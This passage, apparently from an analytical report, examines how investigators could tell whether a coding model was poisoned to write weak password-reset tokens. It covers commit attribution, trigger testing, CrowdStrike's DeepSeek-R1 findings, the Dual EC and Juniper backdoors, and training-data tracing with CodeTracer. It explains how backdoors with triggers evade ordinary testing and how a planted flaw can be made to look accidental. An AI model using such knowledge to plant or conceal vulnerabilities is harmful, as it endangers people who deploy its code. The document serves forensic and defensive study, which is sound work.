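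OpenAI's Codex had the most pull requests of any agent in a comparable dataset, with 814,522, but Khosravani and Mockus found its signature in only 843 commits. They explain that developers often squash these pull requests, combining all the commits into one before merging, which erases the agent's name. If Codex had written thousands of weak reset features, an investigator who looked only at commits would find almost none of them.

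Most signatures also name a tool rather than a model. Cursor can run models from several companies, and any agent may switch to a new version overnight. A trained-in vulnerability belongs to particular versions of a model, so "written with Cursor" narrows the search only a little. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agents record authorship at the time of the commit, in signed data that survives squashing. To trace a vulnerability to one model, that record would need to include the exact model version.

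### Recognising a model's code without a signature

Zhao's team is working on recognising AI-written code from features of the code itself, such as how it names variables and handles errors. Results from real projects suggest this will be difficult.

Horikawa and colleagues removed the signatures from commits in 1,226 repositories and trained detectors to tell agents' commits from human ones. Given one commit of each kind, the best detector ranked the agent's higher about 86% of the time. But agents wrote only 5.9% of the commits in the test, so even a modest error rate on human commits produced many false alarms. At the threshold the researchers used, only 33% of flagged commits came from agents. In a batch of 1,000 commits with 59 by agents, the detector would flag about 88 and be right about 29 of them. Some of the remaining flagged commits may also be agents' work, since the study had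 to count every unsigned commit as human.

The detector also relied mostly on the length of the commit message and the size of the change. Claude Code's typical commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human's. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size using the code changes alone, the detector ranked Claude Code's commit above the human one 53% of the time, barely better than chance. A developer who writes their own commit messages would remove most of the evidence.

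Coding agents seem easier to tell apart from each other than from people. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports an F1 score of 97.2% for identifying which of five agents had submitted a pull request. F1 combines precision with the share of cases found. *AgenTag* (2026) reports 96% after removing explicit signatures, but again this result depended almost entirely on the descriptions and commit messages, and little on the code.

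Laboratory tests on code alone have had much better results. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, had DeepSeek, Claude, Qwen and ChatGPT solve the same programming puzzles in four languages. With all comments removed, their software identified which model wrote the code with an average F1 score of 92.9%. With comments left in, the score was 98.4%. Tihanyi, Cherif and Dubniczky (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, studied 50,000 server programs written by 20 models and found that attribution remained effective after they removed comments and scrambled names and layout.

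Attribution is harder in real projects than in these tests, where every program came entirely from a model and the software chose from a short list that always contained the right answer. In a real project, a person may have edited the agent's code or another model may have rewritten it, and *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) lists rewriting among the main threats to this kind of attribution. The reset token code is also poorly suited to attribution, because a function that creates a random token is simple and may be only three lines long. Guo, Yang and colleagues generally got lower scores on easy puzzles, perhaps because every model solves them in much the same way.

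### What logs could settle

A vendor that keeps its agent's requests and responses could search them for the vulnerable function. A match on several distinctive lines would show which version of the model wrote the code, when, and what the developer had asked for. This would be far better evidence than a judgement based on the code's style.

Developers may have records of their own. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes SWE-chat, a dataset that links transcripts of agent sessions to individual commits and identifies whether a human or an AI wrote them. In August 2026 it covered 205 repositories, 117 of which had no AI-authored commits. The dataset shows that investigators can connect a session to a commit if somebody saved the session.

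Often nobody will have the logs. A vendor may have deleted them or promised a customer not to keep any, and the company that trained an openly downloadable model has no record of what other people do with their copies. The vendor also has a stake in the result, so an outside investigator would want to check how it ran the search. Still, logs from even a few dozen affected projects could be enough for the statistical test below.

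### Testing for a common source

The test compares a model's share of flawed commits with its share of all comparable commits. If a model writes 20% of reset features, it should account for about 20% of the weak ones, unless something about the model or how people use it makes the flaw more common.

In the earlier hypothetical example, the model wrote 20,000 of 100,000 reset features and left a predictable token in 4,200 (21%) of them. Suppose other models and human programmers leave predictable tokens in 3.5% of the remaining 80,000, or 2,800. The suspected model then wrote 20% of all the reset features but 60% of the 7,000 weak ones.

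An investigator wouldn't need to find all 7,000 weak features to notice this. If six of ten independent reports led to the same model, the probability of at least six doing so by chance would be about 0.6%. But even a real pattern wouldn't prove who wrote any particular feature, because an unsigned reset feature with the flaw would have only a 60% chance of being the model's work.

Khosravani and Mockus ran a similar comparison for bugs in general. For each bug that a person fixed, they checked whether an agent had made the previous change to the same file, then divided the agents' share of those changes by their share of all commits. A ratio above 1 would suggest that agents cause more than their share of bugs. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

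They consider this weak evidence, partly because their data lacked many recent commits and the true previous change may have been missing. An average over all bugs also can't rule out one trained-in vulnerability. A model could cause fewer bugs than people overall and still write most of the code that generates weak reset tokens, so an investigator would have to run the test separately for each type of weakness.

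#### Innocent reasons for a high share

The hard part is finding comparable commits, partly because vulnerability rates can vary by programming language. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe in which Python had the highest vulnerability rate for every major AI tool. Suppose predictable tokens appear in 10% of reset features in Python and 2% in other languages, whoever writes them. A model that writes 80% of its reset features in Python will have the flaw in 8.4% of them. If everyone else uses Python 30% of the time, their rate will be 4.4%. The model's rate is almost twice as high, but the difference disappears when the investigator compares Python code only with other Python code.

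The framework can mislead the investigator in the same way, for instance if its standard template contains the weak generator and people happen to use one model with it. The kind of work people assign can also mislead. Among changes whose type they could identify, Khosravani and Mockus found that new features made up 45% of Devin's pull requests but only 21% of its direct commits. A tool that people use to build new features will write more reset links than one they use for repairs, so the investigator should compare reset features with other reset features rather than with all commits.

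One tool can seem to produce more flaws than another just because it signs more of its commits. Two tools might write the same number of reset features with the same number of flaws, but one signs 95% of its commits and the other 10%. About 90% of the signed flawed commits would then name the first tool, although it wrote only half of the flawed code. To correct for this, researchers can compare the share of each tool's signed reset features that have the flaw. This works as long as developers don't remove signatures more often from bad code than from good code.

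Kraishan dealt with some of these problems by comparing agents' pull requests with human ones in the same repositories. For part of their study, Horikawa and colleagues paired commits from the same repository, language, month and size range. Matching this closely makes a comparison fairer but leaves fewer cases, possibly too few for a weakness found in only 50 projects.

Investigators can look for weaknesses in AI-written code without waiting for CVEs to accumulate. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) collected signed AI commits from more than 6,000 repositories and ran static analysis on the code immediately before and after each one. This gives the total number of commits and the number that added a weakness the scanner can detect.

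A detector that is too unreliable to label individual commits could still help with this test. Suppose an investigator uses the best detector from Horikawa and colleagues' study, and the suspected model wrote all the agents' commits. Humans would have written two thirds of the flagged commits, so the sixfold difference in the hypothetical example (21% against 3.5%) would shrink to about 9.3% against 4.1%. That difference would still be easy to see in a few hundred reset features. But it could be misleading, because the detector tends to flag large commits with long messages, which may contain more flaws whoever writes them.

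### Giving the suspected model the same task

If one model accounts for a high share of the flawed commits, the investigator has reason to test it directly. The investigator asks it for a password-reset feature hundreds of times, checks how each result generates its tokens, and repeats the test on earlier versions and other companies' models. The test doesn't require knowing who wrote the code in the original reports.

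To make such tasks realistic, an investigator could follow the example of *SecureVibeBench*, for which Chen, Huang and colleagues built 105 coding tasks from situations in which human developers had introduced vulnerabilities into 41 open-source projects. The investigator could also start from the affected projects and ask for the reset feature again, as Deng and colleagues did in their replay test.

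The number of runs depends on the size of the difference. If *p* is the older version's emission rate and *q* is the newer version's, the usual approximation is:

runs per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% therefore takes 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) ÷ 0.01, or about 290 runs per model.

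| Older version | Newer version | Runs needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | about 36 |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,090 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,310 |

These numbers assume independent runs, but repeating one prompt 290 times mostly measures how the model responds to that prompt. In the replay test, identical runs agreed far more often than independent ones would have. A better test would use 290 different requests, with varied wording and projects, and give the same ones to every model.

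The investigator should also decide in advance which weakness to count. At a 5% threshold, someone who compares two identical models on 100 kinds of weakness will find about five "significant" differences by chance. The standard correction divides the threshold by 100, which raises the number of runs needed from 290 to about 690. The original reports help with choosing the weakness because they already point to the reset token.

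Everything except the model has to stay the same, including the agent program around it. Songwen Zhao (2025) tested models and agent programs on a shared set of tasks and found that both differ in the kinds of weakness they avoid. The vendor may also need to cooperate, since it may have withdrawn the older version of the model.

If the rate is 20% in one version and 30% in the next, and most of the affected code dates from after the newer version's release, that is good evidence that the newer version is the source, but it wouldn't show that anyone had tampered with the training.

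#### When the weakness has a trigger

Any ordinary request can reveal a triggerless weakness, but the same test may find nothing if the weakness has a trigger.

Suppose a certain cue appears in one request in a thousand. The model always writes a predictable token when the cue is present, and otherwise does so 20% of the time, like its predecessor. A sample of 290 ordinary requests has only about a 25% chance of including the cue. If it does, one more predictable token won't stand out among the 58 or so that the investigator already expects. The cue raises the overall rate from 20% to 20.08%, and detecting that difference would take about 3.9 million runs per model.

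The affected projects are a much better place to look, because each may contain the cue. An investigator could replay the original requests with the original files and instructions, then remove one element at a time to see when the weak tokens become less common. This works only if somebody kept the requests. If the cue was a phrase in a prompt that nobody saved, the restored project won't contain it, and the model may write a secure token every time.

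## Telling poisoning from innocent causes

Once an investigator has shown that one version of a model writes predictable tokens far more often than the previous version, they still need to determine whether someone caused the change deliberately.

Even a test that only predictable tokens can pass may have been written innocently. An engineer who wants the test to give the same result every time might fix the generator's starting state and compare each token with a stored value. Secure tokens would fail, and training would favour predictable ones just as it would under sabotage. The innocent and sabotaged tests could have identical code, so someone would have to find out who wrote the test and why to tell which it was.

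### Five possible causes

The possible causes should leave somewhat different patterns:

| Cause | Where the weakness would appear | What else one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Bad practice in public code | In many companies' models, at similar rates | Other old mistakes from the same tutorials |
| Tests that never checked security | Wherever insecure code works as well as secure code | Many kinds of hidden flaw, with no clear favourite |
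| Side effect of unrelated training | In prompts about a related subject | Refusals, odd answers and a mixture of flaws |
| Tampering by an outsider | In every model trained on the tampered source | One chosen flaw, perhaps with a trigger |
| Tampering by an insider or the developer | In one developer's models | One chosen flaw, and perhaps gaps in internal records |

When a model writes vulnerable code, the natural first guess is that it learned bad practice from public code. Kahn and Hastings cite a study of nine models in which more than 62% of the generated code was vulnerable and the models barely differed, as we would expect if they had learned from similar examples. A flaw that only one model writes needs another explanation, but that could also be innocent, such as its developer having bought a large collection of old Python code.

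Tests that ignore security can't easily explain a sudden rise in insecure code, because they reward secure and insecure attempts equally. The rate would rise only if secure attempts failed more often for some other reason, such as a missing library on the test machine.

Training data can also change a model's behaviour without the developer choosing to change it. Osmonbekov (2026) describes research which found that Chinese state media in training data influenced how models answered questions about China. GPT-4o and Claude Opus, both American models, gave answers more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English.

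An outsider who poisons public code can't control which companies collect it, but an insider can change one company's private tests. People outside the company couldn't tell whether the insider acted alone or followed company policy, because the only difference is whether anybody approved the change.

A weakness that appears with some prompts but not others isn't a sure sign of a planted trigger, because wording alone can change how secure an unpoisoned model's code is. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) found this effect, and in *Usability as a Weapon* (2026), prompts that presented security as an obstacle to flexibility got insecure code out of GPT-5.2-chat in 98.1% of attempts.

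### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports the best-known pattern of this kind in a released model. CrowdStrike, a security software company, tested DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released for anyone to download. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service couldn't affect the results.

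The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. The model's standing instructions described it as a helpful assistant that generates code, and the researchers added phrases about the client that were unrelated to the tasks, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". The model did each task five times under each of 121 versions of the instructions, which gave 30,250 responses.

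Another language model scored each response from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person rated 85 of the responses to check the scores, and the scoring model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

The share of vulnerable code rose from 19% when the prompt had no added phrase to 27.2% when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

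That single comparison is weak evidence. Each version of the instructions had 250 responses, so 27.2% is 68 programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the usual rate. If the responses were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time, or three or four times in 120 such comparisons. The wider pattern is stronger evidence, because CrowdStrike also found significant increases for Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The list of phrases is consistent with each political phrase having appeared with 12 kinds of client, which would give about 3,000 responses per phrase.

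In a follow-up, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur group. The model built a working site with a sign-up form and an admin panel that anyone could open without logging in. The researchers repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A site for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

#### CrowdStrike's explanation

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, although this looks like a trigger. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to comply. The model could have learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad and then behaved badly when they appeared. CrowdStrike suggests that this may be emergent misalignment, in which training on one subject unexpectedly changes a model's behaviour on others.

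Some details support an innocent explanation. The model refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its visible reasoning, so the same words affected more than code security. The flaws also varied, and one program for the Tibetan bank wasn't valid PHP. A saboteur would want code that runs, so that the customer would deploy it.

The largest increase in the figures CrowdStrike first released, in September 2025, was for Islamic State. Tom's Hardware gives a rate of 42.1%, and The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* gives a baseline of about 23%, slightly above the 19% baseline CrowdStrike published in November. Most governments regard Islamic State as a terrorist group, so this result fits a general association with disapproved groups better than a list of Beijing's targets.

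TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* lists deliberate sabotage as one possible explanation, but adds that the training data may simply contain worse code from some regions. CrowdStrike's test can't rule out the second explanation, because every place on its list of geopolitical phrases except the United States is politically sensitive in China. Adding Bhutan or Bolivia would have helped show whether the model reacts to politics or just writes worse code for places rarely mentioned alongside software in its training data.

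### Attempts to repeat the result

*Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, a forum post by gersonkroiz, describes four attempts to find the effect. The first copied CrowdStrike's approach, running 20 tasks five times each with two political phrases and a control. The second asked the judge yes-or-no questions about particular flaws, and another used static analysis to score 282 samples from an existing security benchmark. None showed a noticeable difference. DeepSeek-R1 also solved ordinary programming problems normally, even when the prompt was much more hostile to the Chinese government.

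These tests were too small to refute the original result. Detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% with the usual 80% chance of success takes about 410 runs per condition, and the copy of CrowdStrike's test had 100. The judge in that copy also rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without political phrases, which left little room for an increase. According to the post, its team had no security background and CrowdStrike had left out many details. CrowdStrike's article doesn't list the 50 tasks or the judge's instructions, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly, and the effect remains plausible but unconfirmed.

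Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) describes the test in which Qwen3-Coder's vulnerabilities rose by 130% for a US government user. The test used phrases like CrowdStrike's, but the vulnerability score of a later DeepSeek model, V4-Pro, rose by only 5%. According to TechSpot, code for the United States had been the most secure in CrowdStrike's September figures. These results don't look much like a single campaign against American users.

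The technical appendix from Booz Allen describes some useful controls. Most of the politically sensitive requests about China had a matching request about Russia, which helps separate reluctance to help American agencies from reluctance to offend Beijing. But the analysts scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs. If those were spread evenly over the five models and 27 phrases, there would be seven or eight runs for each combination. The text also says the Chinese models refused the China version in every case, while the chart shows average refusal rates between 8% and 80%.

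One of the tasks asked for a login system that lets users reset their passwords with an emailed token. Booz Allen may therefore already have data on the feature that a predictable token would affect, but it doesn't report results for that feature separately.

Outside experts drew different conclusions. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Fox News that Booz Allen hadn't published enough evidence to verify its causal claims, and that its prompts were unnatural. Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, found the study credible but thought it "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had planted these triggers on purpose. Like CrowdStrike, he suspected the triggers were a side effect of political training.

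A refusal rule that only partly works could make a model's code worse, even if nobody wanted insecure code. In one of Booz Allen's own examples, MiniMax M2.5 was asked for missile-related code. It cited a rule against military work in its reasoning but still wrote the code, with six references to libraries that don't exist.

### Why strong evidence can still leave poisoning unlikely

How strongly such a finding should make an investigator suspect poisoning depends on how common poisoning is. If one suspicious pattern in 1,000 is planted, and the evidence is 20 times as likely under poisoning as under an innocent cause (appearing, for example, in 80% of planted cases and 4% of innocent ones), then a pattern with that evidence has about a 2% chance of being planted.

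If 100 out of 100,000 patterns were planted and the other 99,900 were innocent, the evidence would appear in 80 of the planted patterns and 3,996 of the innocent ones. Of the 4,076 patterns showing the evidence, 80 would be planted, or about 2%.

The same calculation is quicker with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio = (1 ÷ 999) × 20 ≈ 0.02

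The likelihood ratio is the 20 in this example. The table shows how the probability of poisoning changes with the ratio and the starting assumption:

| Likelihood ratio | If 1 in 10,000 is planted | If 1 in 1,000 is planted | If 1 in 100 is planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% | 2% | 17% |
| 200 | 2% | 17% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 91% | 99% |

There are no confirmed cases of poisoning to count, so nobody knows how common it is. People with the same test results can disagree about whether a model was poisoned because they started with different views of how likely a developer or government is to try it.

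The DeepSeek pattern probably deserves a likelihood ratio well below 20, because political training could produce the same pattern by accident. A clever attacker might keep the effect small and messy so that it looked accidental, but that possibility doesn't strengthen the case for sabotage. The better an attacker imitates an accident, the closer the ratio gets to 1, and a ratio of 1 leaves the probability of sabotage unchanged.

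### Evidence that would count for more

A narrow, arbitrary trigger would be much more suspicious than a political one. Words such as "Tibet" have many associations that a model could pick up by accident. An accidental association would be much less plausible if the model wrote predictable security tokens only when a file contained a meaningless eight-character string, and stopped when one character changed. The investigator would still need to check whether the string comes from a public project that uses weak tokens.

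Investigators should also consider who can exploit the weakness. Anyone who understands Python's ordinary random number generator can attack a predictable password reset token, so that flaw doesn't suggest a culprit. If the model instead wrote login code that accepts any session signed with a particular key, and only one person held the matching private key, that person would have an obvious motive for poisoning the model. But the model may have copied a sample key from a tutorial, so investigators should first search for the key in public code.

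A flaw that first appears abruptly in one model version is weaker evidence of poisoning, because developers often change their data and tests between versions. The evidence is stronger if predictable tokens jump from 5% to 60% while other weaknesses stay the same.

Altered records are the strongest of these signs of deliberate poisoning. If a log shows that someone added a check to the test suite and then backdated the change, carelessness is a poor explanation. Missing entries alone are weaker evidence, because a company may have lost them while moving its files.

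Different kinds of evidence can combine to make a strong case for poisoning. If an arbitrary trigger has a likelihood ratio of 20, an abrupt start 5 and an altered record 50, multiplying them gives 5,000, which raises the probability of poisoning from 1 in 1,000 to about 83%. But the ratios can be multiplied this way only if the clues are independent. A new batch of training data could innocently cause both an odd association and an abrupt start, and multiplying their ratios would then count the same cause twice.

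### How suspicion of Dual_EC_DRBG hardened

Cryptographers spent years on a similar question about Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardized in June 2006. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) trace its history in *Dual EC*.

The generator keeps a secret number *s*, called its state, and uses two published points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*. A computer can easily multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work out the number from the result. If x( ) means a point's first coordinate, each step is:

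output = x(s·Q), without its first two bytes

next state = x(s·P)

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = d·Q. From an output, that person can recover s·Q by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bytes. Multiplying s·Q by *d* gives s·P, whose first coordinate is the next state. They can then compute everything the generator will produce. Without *d*, nobody knows a practical way to do this.

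Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft presented this attack in August 2007. They said only that a back door was possible, because a suitable *d* always exists and the mathematics can't show whether anyone knows it. NIST kept the algorithm and wrote to the security specialist Bruce Schneier that it had "no evidence that anyone has, or will ever have" the secret numbers.

The evidence that the weakness in Dual EC was deliberate came from documents. In September 2013 the New York Times reported that classified memos appeared to confirm that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had engineered it. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual EC the default in one of RSA's products.

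In emails from October 2004, made public in 2014, John Kelsey of NIST asked where *Q* had come from. Don Johnson, who had presented the algorithm at a NIST workshop, replied that *Q* was essentially the public key for some random private key. He added that the NSA had blocked another way of generating *Q* and that he wasn't allowed to discuss that method publicly. The other method would have made it much harder for the designers to know *d*.

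According to Kelsey, the NSA said it had generated the points in a secure, classified way and wanted existing devices to be able to pass certification. That account might have remained believable alongside any one of these documents, but the payment and the memos together made it much harder to believe. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the available evidence strongly suggests a deliberate, coordinated attack. By then, six years after Shumow and Ferguson's talk, dozens of commercial software libraries offered the algorithm.

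#### The Juniper sequel

In 2008, the network equipment maker Juniper Networks added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system for its virtual private network (VPN) devices. These devices encrypt traffic between offices. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* reconstructs what happened from dozens of old versions of the software.

Juniper used its own *Q* and said that a second generator processed the output, which would have blocked the attack, but the second generator never ran because two parts of the program shared a loop counter that had already reached its end. The same release also increased the length of a random value that the devices reveal to outsiders from 20 bytes to 32, and the attack needs about 26 bytes. Each change could pass for an ordinary engineering decision or mistake, but together they let anyone who knew *d* read the traffic.

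By September 2012, somebody had replaced Juniper's *Q* with a different one and changed the expected answer in the software's self-test to match. For about three years, whoever chose the new *Q* could presumably decrypt some customers' traffic. The output looked the same as before, so testing the output would not have exposed the change.

Juniper found the altered code in an internal review and announced in December 2015 that it was unauthorised. Intent is fairly clear because the company could compare the code with what it had approved, and whoever changed *Q* had also made sure the self-test would still pass.

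The changes from 2008 are much harder to judge. As far as the researchers know, Juniper's own engineers made them. The researchers write that it might be possible to learn why from the company's version-control system, bug reports, emails and staff, but not from the software alone. Juniper told congressional investigators that it had added Dual EC at a customer's request, but CyberScoop reports that the company refused to name the customer. According to SecurityWeek, Juniper also said that nobody involved in the decision still worked there.

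A Bloomberg investigation, carried in The Star as *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021), reported that the Pentagon had tied some contracts to the algorithm and that hackers linked to the Chinese government had made the 2012 change. If these accounts are right, an agency designed the weakness, a company installed it to please a customer, and foreign hackers took it over. It may be just as hard to name a single party responsible for a weakness planted in a coding model.

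### When intent makes no difference

The owner of an online shop with predictable password-reset tokens might reasonably not care whether the flaw came from poisoning or an innocent cause. Attackers can exploit it either way, and the owner has to fix it before anyone finds out about it.

Suppose that fixing the token costs $2,000, a successful attack would cost $100,000, and the chance of an attack is 5% if the flaw is accidental and 50% if somebody planted it and knows where to look. If the probability of poisoning is 2%, the chance of an attack is 0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 50% = 5.9%, for an expected loss of $5,900. If poisoning is impossible, the expected loss is $5,000. Both losses exceed the $2,000 cost of the fix, so the owner should fix the token now.

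Both precedents support acting early. NIST kept Dual EC because it had no evidence that anyone held the secret numbers, but it could have removed the danger without knowing whether anyone did. Juniper's first repair in 2015 restored its original *Q*, which undid the intruder's work but kept a design that Juniper knew somebody could exploit. The company committed to removing Dual EC only after the press covered the researchers' findings.

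Harm can also be recorded without a judgment about intent. An incident monitor hosted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classed CrowdStrike's finding as an AI incident because biased output had affected the quality and availability of code. The entry, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), does not claim that DeepSeek intended the harm.

Booz Allen's recommendations show the limits of this argument. The company wants the US government to block Chinese models by default, although it has no proof of intent. A rule based only on the security of the code would have restricted Qwen3-Coder and allowed Kimi K2.5, which had the best score in the test. Blocking both makes more sense if the concern is who controls the models, or their political refusals, which Booz Allen also cites. Help Net Security notes that the company sells AI evaluation services,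 so it would benefit from more demand for such tests.

### Who still needs an answer

Investigators need to know whether the weakness was deliberate because a saboteur may have planted others. Correcting the faulty check may be enough if a careless engineer wrote it, but if an insider tampered with it, the developer also has to examine everything else that person could change and stop them from doing it again.

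Courts may also need to know whether a vulnerability was planted deliberately. A customer might be able to show negligence without proving that anyone meant harm, but a prosecutor alleging sabotage would normally have to prove intent. A probability of 2%, or even 83%, wouldn't be enough for a criminal conviction.

Finding the source of the weakness is perhaps most urgent for other customers of the same data supplier. If an outsider poisoned a collection of coding tasks that five companies bought, and one company discovers the weakness, the other four may be unknowingly training it into their own models. They need to know whether the problem came from the shared data or from the first company's private tests, but they don't need to know who caused it. The supplier can warn them before anyone has established whether the weakness was planted deliberately.

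Some accounts of the DeepSeek study went further than its evidence. The verb "injects" in VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* suggests a deliberate act, and FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, linked the findings to threats of adversarial influence and cyber espionage. CrowdStrike itself had said it lacked the information to assess the reason for the findings.

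At a 2% probability of poisoning, 49 of every 50 accusations would be false. An engineer could lose a career, or a small supplier its customers, because of a badly written test. Developers who expect such accusations may become less willing to publish their models or report flaws they find. A false accusation can also end the search before the real cause is found. If a company fires the engineer but never corrects the test, the next version of the model will also learn to write predictable tokens.

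## Searching the training records for the cause

An outside investigator can ask a model for reset features and count the weak ones, but only the developer can look at what the model learned from. The developer may have the training files, the tests, the score of every attempt and copies of the model saved at different points in training. Where to look depends on how the model picked up the weakness. If it learned to write predictable reset tokens from poisoned files, the developer can search those files for the insecure code, but there may be no such file if it learned the habit from a tampered test.

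### From a bad completion to its source

*Poison Forensics* (Shan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the idea of tracing a poisoned model's output back to its training data. Its method groups training examples by their estimated influence on the model, discards the groups with no link to the bad output, and repeats this until only suspect examples remain. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) introduced CodeTracer, which traces a poisoned code completion model's output to its training data by comparing the code itself.

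CodeTracer starts with a user's report of a malicious completion. In one example, a programmer is writing a Python function that displays a web page. The model completes it with code that uses jinja2, a library for building pages from templates, but skips the usual cleaning of input. An attacker may then be able to run code on the server. The completion also imports the library under the name `alias`, which makes the problem harder for a scanner to spot.

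A language model first turns the report into a fingerprint, a structured description of the flaw. The fingerprint gives the type of weakness, its simplest form, why it is dangerous, other ways of writing it, and tricks that could disguise it. It also includes the vulnerable lines of code.

Asking a language model to read every training file would take too long, so CodeTracer next narrows the search. A smaller model converts the bad lines into a list of numbers that represents what the code does, and does the same for each function in each training file. CodeTracer scores each file by its function most similar to the bad lines, so an attacker can't hide a malicious function by surrounding it with harmless ones. It keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.

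Finally, a language model compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and marks whether the file contains the same unsafe logic.

To test this, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen, an openly available completion model, on 80,000 clean Python files from GitHub mixed with poisoned ones. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller collection. The eight main attacks ranged from plainly insecure examples to code that CodeBreaker had disguised. Seven used 20 poisoned files each, and the eighth, TrojanPuzzle, used 140 because it needs seven versions of every example. The researchers tried each attack with three weaknesses: unsafe use of jinja2, web requests with certificate checking switched off, and a server that accepts connections from any network.

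CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in any of the 24 combinations. Ten earlier methods missed between 17% and 100%. *Poison Forensics* had the best result of the ten, 17%, but missed as many as 89% in other combinations, apparently because poisoned code resembles ordinary code too closely to form a group of its own. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, since several were designed for other jobs, such as finding which agent in a team made a mistake.

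A trace with CodeTracer took less than a minute and cost about $0.33. Removing the flagged files cut the share of test prompts that produced malicious code from 17–89% to 3% or less, which is good evidence that CodeTracer had found the files responsible.

#### Forty innocent files

In the test of the simplest attack with jinja2, CodeTracer wrongly flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files. This is a false positive rate of 0.05%, which the paper rounds to 0.00. But there were only 20 poisoned files to find, and CodeTracer found nearly all of them, so it flagged about 60 files in total:

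innocent share of flagged files = 40 ÷ (40 + 20) ≈ 67%

About two in three flagged files were therefore clean. Across all the tests with 20 poisoned files, the share of flagged files that were clean ranged from about 56% to 78%. For TrojanPuzzle it was 17% to 28%, mainly because there were seven times as many poisoned files.

The narrowing step also greatly reduces the false positive rate, because it rules out most clean files before the language model reads anything. For a single report, the model reads 500 files, about 480 of them clean, so 40 wrong flags would mean it misjudges one clean file in 12.

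A list of 60 suspect files is still far easier to check by hand than 80,000 files. But a developer who treated the list as proof and blocked everyone whose code appeared on it would mostly be blocking people who had done nothing wrong.

Some of the innocent files probably do contain the unsafe pattern, because programmers also make these mistakes by accident. The problem could be much worse for the reset token. Suppose 2,000 training files generate predictable tokens through carelessness and an attacker has added 20 more. The 2,000 could fill all 500 places on the shortlist, and even a perfect judge would then flag 500 flawed files but none of the attacker's.

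#### What CodeTracer takes for granted

CodeTracer is designed for cases where somebody already knows the completion is malicious. Gao and colleagues exclude bad completions that poisoning didn't cause, so the tool can't help decide whether a weak token came from poisoning. If the model had learned it from old tutorials, CodeTracer would return those tutorials.

The developer must also have kept the fine-tuning data, and the original model must have been free of the weakness. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model could search all its own files and find nothing, because the weakness was in the model before fine-tuning.

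CodeTracer also relies on honest reports. An attacker could invent a completion that closely resembles a competitor's code, and the trace would lead to the competitor. Gao and colleagues suggest having a person screen the reports. The developer could also run the reported prompt on a saved copy of the model and check whether it produces the same completion.

All the tests used completion models, and the paper leaves coding agents to future work. An agent may write a reset feature over dozens of steps, reading files and running tests, so there may be no single prompt and completion to start the search from.

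### Comparing gradients

CodeTracer can find only files that contain something like the bad code. A gradient comparison could also find training examples that teach the weakness without containing similar code.

A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. For any piece of text, a developer can calculate a gradient, a list of the direction and relative size of the change to each weight that would make the text more likely. Training on a file moves the weights roughly along that file's gradient. If the file's gradient points the same way as the gradient of the weak reset code, training on the file probably made the model more likely to write that code.

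A common measure of whether two gradients *a* and *b* point the same way is:

similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching entries of a and b and adding the results. Suppose a model had only two weights and the gradient of the weak code was (3, 4). A training file with the gradient (6, 8) has a similarity of (18 + 32) ÷ (5 × 10) = 1, so training on it moves the model directly towards the weak code. A file with the gradient (4, −3) has a similarity of 0, so training on it moves the model neither towards the weak code nor away from it.

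For a model with 7 billion weights, one gradient stored at two bytes per entry takes 14 gigabytes, and the gradients for 939,343 training examples would take about 13 million gigabytes. Gao and colleagues rule out gradient methods partly because developers don't usually keep gradients. But a developer who has kept the training data and a copy of the model can recalculate them, and researchers have found ways to store much less.

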